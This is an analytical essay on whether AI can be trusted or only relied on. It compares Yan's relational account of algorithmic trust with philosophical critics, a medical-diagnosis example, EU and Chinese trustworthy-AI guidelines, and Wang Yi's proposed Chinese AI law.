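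Fang's account is a good answer to anyone who thinks "trustworthy AI" means only "reliable AI", because Fang asks whether a function is worth performing as well as whether the system performs it consistently. But the account doesn't meet Ryan's demand for a trustee that can answer for its actions. Fang calls AI a "quasi-agent" (准行动者), which can do some things relatively independently but isn't a full moral agent, and assigns the blame to people. Fang also describes trusting AI as making its competence part of one's own plans without rechecking all its work every time, but a traveller does the same with a station clock.

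In her 2023 abstract, He Li says critics and defenders of trustworthy AI both wrongly start from a model of interpersonal trust centred on the trustor. In her view, defenders have tried to sort AI into grades or trust into layers, but have not justified the concept. She proposes looking instead at the AI's own trustworthiness and the traits that make it up.

This helps in one respect, because whether the diagnostic system deserved the doctor's confidence doesn't depend on how confident he felt. But Ryan's objection is already about the trustee, since he says that AI lacks emotion and can't bear responsibility. To answer him, He Li needs traits that make a system trustworthy without either, and she doesn't name any in the abstract. Function-based obligations and well-matched competence might qualify, but neither solves the problem of responsibility.

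### Trust in doctors and trust in diagnostic systems

Xu considers trust from the patient's side, defining it as willingly depending on someone while believing that they can do what is needed and will do it with good intentions, or at least without bad ones. Since he doesn't require goodwill and a machine has no malice, its lack of feeling isn't an obvious barrier to trust. His case against trusting opaque medical AI depends instead on what modern patients base their trust on.

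Patients once knew their doctor personally, often as a neighbour, and trusted him as they would a friend. Most now meet a stranger in a hospital. According to Xu, they trust the stranger partly because of the doctor's role, partly because of how this doctor behaves, and partly because the hospital protects their rights. Informed consent is central to that protection. The patient learns about her condition, the available treatments, the reasons for them and their risks, and then decides. Xu argues that a black-box system can't give reasons for its diagnosis, so trust in it has to be blind.

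He adds a thought experiment about accuracy in which four diseases need very different treatments: rest for A, painkillers and sleep for B, antibiotics for C, and amputation for D. Given certain symptoms, a doctor narrows the diagnosis to A or B. An AI system is right more often, but it narrows the diagnosis to A or D. If the doctor is wrong, a patient who needed only rest takes some unnecessary painkillers, but if the system is wrong, the patient may lose a leg. Greater accuracy therefore doesn't guarantee greater safety, and many people would reasonably choose the doctor.

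The same reasoning applies to missed tumours, since a system could miss fewer than doctors do but more of the fast-growing ones. Still, testers can discover many such patterns without understanding how the system works, by running it on scans with known diagnoses. The thought experiment is therefore a stronger argument for testing what kinds of mistakes a system makes than for refusing to use any system nobody can fully explain. Xu's caution has more force for rare mistakes, which the tests may not catch.

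His argument from informed consent is also weaker than it appears. Patients regularly consent to drugs whose workings scientists don't fully understand, as long as they know the likely benefits and risks. Simion and Kelp argue that a diagnostic system needn't be particularly explainable to patients to be trustworthy, because explaining a complicated diagnosis would give most laypeople little understanding of it. A credit-scoring system is different, since a rejected borrower needs to know what to change. Still, even without a technical explanation, a patient can benefit from knowing that the doctor used the system, how often it misses tumours like hers and whether the doctor checked its answer.

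If the doctor kept all this from her, she has a strong complaint against him. He let her believe she was relying on his judgement when she was relying on software. She might feel betrayed even if the system was more accurate than him. Under Xu's more modest proposal, which would help to prevent this, the doctor should be able to find out why he and the system disagree, or why two systems disagree, and explain it to the patient.

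### The missed tumour on Yan's account

If algorithmic trust is a fusion, the missed tumour can damage the patient's trust in her doctor as well as the doctor's trust in the system. Song and Yan blame flaws in how people apply algorithms and call for stronger legal regulation, so they seem to place responsibility on people and institutions. In their abstract, they don't say how to divide it between the doctor, the hospital and the company.

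Whether the system could betray the patient depends on what Yan means by trust in AI. If she means an attitude so minimal that two programs could have it towards each other, the idea of betrayal makes no sense, and Ryan would call the attitude reliance. If she means something more demanding, she needs to answer Ryan's objection about responsibility, which Simion and Kelp, Fang and He Li all leave unanswered in their replies.

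She could also accept Ryan's point and keep much of her account. Algorithmic trust would then combine reliance on a system with trust in the people who build it, test it and vouch for it. The patient could say that the system failed and that the doctor or the company betrayed her. But Yan would have to give up her claim that AI systems trust one another, because two programs exchanging data would only be relying on each other.

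## How does Yan's account compare with European and Chinese guidelines?

Someone who accepts Ryan's objection can still rely on a machine and trust the people behind it. The EU guidelines come close to this position, even though "trustworthy AI" is in their title. The main Chinese documents differ over how important trustworthiness is, but most of them tie it closely to human control.

### The EU guidelines

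The High-Level Expert Group released a draft in December 2018, received more than 500 comments on it, and presented the final text on 8 April 2019. As the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) summarises it, trustworthy AI should be lawful, ethical and robust. Robustness has a social side as well as a technical one, since a system that works in the laboratory can still do harm where people use it. The ethical part rests on four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability, which means being open about what a system does and explaining its decisions as far as possible. The group turned these into seven requirements:

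- *Human agency and oversight.* People can make informed decisions, and someone properly oversees the system.
- *Technical robustness and safety.* The system is accurate, reliable and secure, and there is a fallback plan if it fails.
- *Privacy and data governance.* Developers protect personal data and control its quality and who can use it.
- *Transparency.* People know they are dealing with AI, know its limits, and get explanations suited to them.
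- *Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness.* Developers avoid unfair bias and make the system accessible to people with disabilities.
- *Societal and environmental well-being.* The system benefits everyone, including future generations.
- *Accountability.* Auditors can examine the algorithms, data and design, and people who suffer harm can get redress.

The group wanted people to be able to trust more than the product, although its list resembles a product specification. In its glossary, the group borrows a definition of trust as a set of beliefs about another party's benevolence, competence, integrity and predictability, a willingness to depend on that party in a risky situation, or both. It concedes there that trust might not be something to ascribe to machines, and extends trust to all the people and processes in a system's life cycle. A hospital buying a diagnostic system would therefore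 have to ask who trained it and who will maintain it, as well as how often it misses tumours.

In *Should We Trust Artificial Intelligence?*, Sutrop (2019) complains that the group doesn't explain what trust is, ignores the difference between trust and reliance, and leaves it unclear what happens when its values conflict. The first complaint is too strong, because the group's glossary borrows a definition of trust. The second is fair, because that definition puts benevolence, which Baier thinks trust requires, next to predictability, which is enough for reliance. On conflicts, the group asks developers to reason about trade-offs and document them, but it doesn't rank the values.

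In July 2020 the group published a checklist that developers and users of AI can apply to their own systems. The guidelines are voluntary, but the EU's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, is binding law. Its obligations apply in stages.

### The Chinese documents

Ten weeks after the EU guidelines, a national expert committee under China's science ministry issued eight principles for "responsible AI". The word 可信赖, "trustworthy", occurs once in these 2019 principles, under the heading "safe and controllable". Under that principle, AI systems should keep improving their transparency, explainability, reliability and controllability, and should gradually become auditable, open to supervision, traceable and trustworthy. DigiChina's *Translation* (2019), from a Stanford University project, keeps the word "gradually". The Chinese committee treats trustworthiness as a goal that developers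 approach over time, whereas the European group lists requirements that a system should meet before anyone calls it trustworthy.

The Chinese committee also includes fairness, privacy and accountability, but as principles separate from trustworthiness. The two groups therefore agree more about what AI should be like than about what "trustworthy" covers.

The word has a broader meaning in the July 2021 white paper on trustworthy AI by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government research institute, and JD Explore Academy, the research arm of the retailer JD.com. There, 可信 covers five characteristics: reliability and controllability, transparency and explainability, data protection, clear responsibility, and diversity and inclusion. Controllability is thus part of trustworthiness, the reverse of the 2019 principles, in which trustworthiness is part of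 "safe and controllable".

In September 2021 the national committee issued a set of ethical norms to put its principles into practice. They contain six basic requirements and 18 specific ones for managing, developing, supplying and using AI. One of the six is 确保可控可信, "ensure that AI is controllable and trustworthy". The committee explains this requirement in terms of control. People should have full decision-making power and the right to choose whether to accept an AI service or leave an interaction with it, as the South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI gets ethical guidelines for the first time* reported.

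Control of this kind protects people only if they have an alternative. A borrower may refuse to let an algorithm score her, but that helps her little if every bank uses one. A supervisor who can overrule a system also may not use that power well. Krügel and colleagues found that human oversight did not correct people's overconfidence in corrupted algorithms, and described untrained supervisors as "zombies in the loop". Their finding raises doubts about both the European requirement of oversight and the Chinese emphasis on control.

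The OECD classes the 2021 norms as non-binding. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology also points out in *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021) that the committee specified no enforcement method or punishment. According to CADE's *China issues guideline on ethics review for artificial intelligence*, several Chinese government departments have since issued a trial framework for reviewing AI systems before and during deployment, with attention to human well-being, fairness and reliability.

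On 17 July 2026, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, Xi Jinping said that AI should become humanity's 可信工具. The phrase appears as "a trusted tool for humanity" in the bilingual text on a Chinese government site. But 可信 can mean either "trusted" or "trustworthy", and "trustworthy" suits the context better. Xi used the phrase in a passage on keeping AI "secure and controllable", and went on to call for laws, technical monitoring, early warnings and emergency responses that would keep AI under human control. These measures are ways of making AI safer, but they might not make people trust it more.

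The phrase's use of "tool" fits Ryan's view, since people ordinarily rely on tools and blame whoever made or used them badly. Fang takes the phrase as a reminder to ask whether AI is really trustworthy, not only whether it is cleverer or more efficient. But calling AI a tool is hard to reconcile with Fang's own view of it as a "quasi-agent".

### Where Yan differs from the guidelines

Yan doesn't mention any of these documents in the three sentences from 2019 or the abstract from 2024. Li and Du make the connection with the EU guidelines themselves. Yan could have known the European draft when she wrote her 2019 paper, which came out two years before the white paper and the norms. None of this shows influence in either direction. Her 2023 title shares the phrase "responsible AI" with the 2019 principles, but many companies and researchers around the world use it too. Any comparison has to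 start from her general claims about trust, and she might not accept the result.

Yan differs from the guidelines most clearly on what trust applies to. The European group applies it to AI systems and the people and processes around them, and the Chinese committee applies it to AI systems. Neither has an obvious counterpart to Yan's trust between AI systems. This omission could matter because two trading programs might each pass every test on the European list and still drive a price down by reacting to each other. Yan's account gives an inspector a reason to examine how programs interact, even if "trust" is the wrong word for it.

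She also treats trust as a relation, since she makes it the basis of the connection between people and AI, while the guidelines mostly list properties. Fang points out that properties such as safety, fairness and transparency are important, but listing them doesn't explain why they make a system trustworthy or how they are connected. Fang adds that an excellent model becomes untrustworthy when someone deploys it where it doesn't fit, so trustworthiness can't belong to the product alone.

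Lists have a practical advantage, however. An inspector can check whether a company kept its records, but it is hard to see how anyone would check for a fusion of technological and interpersonal trust. In *Ethical Principles and Governance Technology Development of AI in China* (2020), Wu Wenjun, Huang Tiejun and Gong Ke suggest a way to combine the two approaches. They want engineers to test a system's behaviour, prove mathematically that it is reliable, explain its inner workings, and trace its data and decisions, to produce evidence that could support public trust.

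Different people need different parts of this evidence. On their account, users affected by a decision are entitled to understand the reasons for it, engineers need to diagnose faults, managers need to see whether their staff followed ethical standards, and government auditors need the system's history when they investigate an accident. A property such as traceability is then valuable for what it lets one party show another. Yan's relational view could use a list of this kind, which would be better if it stated whom each item is meant to reassure.

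The differences over responsibility are smaller. The European group wants mechanisms for accountability and redress. The Chinese committee's 2019 principle of "shared responsibility" calls for clear duties for developers, users and 受用者, the people on the receiving end, whom DigiChina calls "beneficiaries". Its 2021 norms make human beings ultimately responsible. Song and Yan also seem to hold people responsible. None of them settles how to divide the blame in a particular case, and blame can be shared too widely. A patient harmed by a diagnostic system could reasonably object to being given duties when she had no say in whether the hospital used it.

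### Trust as a selling point

In *The trustification of AI* (2024), Bareis argues that EU policy uses trust to promote AI without explaining what trust is. He writes that trust in the AI Act is more a European "selling point" than a defined concept. The Act's purpose is to improve the internal market and promote the uptake of trustworthy AI. Companies or outside assessors certify that high-risk systems conform to its rules. In his view, the EU presents this conformity as trustworthiness, which makes the argument roughly circular: AI regulated by the EU is trustworthy because the EU regulates it.

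Yan overstates the case in saying that the whole EU regulatory framework lacks a definition of trust. The 2019 guidelines define it in their glossary, although they aren't law. His evidence about motives is stronger. In a 2020 white paper, the European Commission called trustworthiness "a prerequisite" for the uptake of digital technology. The AI HLEG's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) had already argued that an ethical approach would generate user trust and help AI to spread.

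Chinese officials have a similar motive. Xue Lan, the Tsinghua University professor who chaired the national committee, explained the 2021 norms in an interview on the university's website. He said that if people ignore the small problems of a new technology, these can build up until the whole of society opposes the technology and it can't develop further.

Wanting acceptance isn't a fault in itself. A restaurant that keeps its kitchen clean to win customers' trust still has a clean kitchen. It becomes a problem when winning trust is easier than deserving it. Bareis also points out that distrust can be healthy, because citizens who complain about a badly used system help expose it. A government that judged its policy by how much people trust AI would have to count those complaints as a failure.

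Wang Yi gives trust more legal substance. The opening clause of the proposed Chinese AI law would list a trustworthy order for applying AI among the law's purposes, along with protecting people's rights and promoting the technology's healthy development. Wang Yi calls this approach "relational" because the law would deal with what developers, platforms, users and regulators can expect of one another. Users need to trust the technology, and companies need to trust that the rules will stay stable.

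Several of the detailed proposals would give people something to enforce. In high-risk uses such as medical diagnosis and lending, developers would have to explain in plain language what a decision was based on, and users could then challenge it. Wang Yi also suggests different liability rules for different stages. Courts would presume that developers were at fault for harm arising from design unless they proved otherwise. Once a system was serving the public, liability would be mainly strict, which means that a victim wouldn't have to prove carelessness. A company whose algorithm discriminated would have to pay compensation, publish its plan for fixing the problem and accept outside supervision.

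These measures answer much of Bareis's complaint because they go beyond a slogan and let a rejected borrower demand reasons and a review. But Wang Yi also wants users to accept AI, and expects the law to make them more willing to adopt AI products and to enlarge the market for those products.

Wang Yi's proposal would even reward companies for seeming trustworthy. Regulators would measure users' trust, partly through questionnaires and complaints, and simplify supervision for highly trusted companies. A company could improve its score with a friendlier chatbot or a good advertising campaign. Regulators would also assess how well companies protect rights and disclose information, and would use outside testers, which would limit the damage. But a company that people trust without good reason needs closer supervision, and regulators can't identify such a company by surveying its users.
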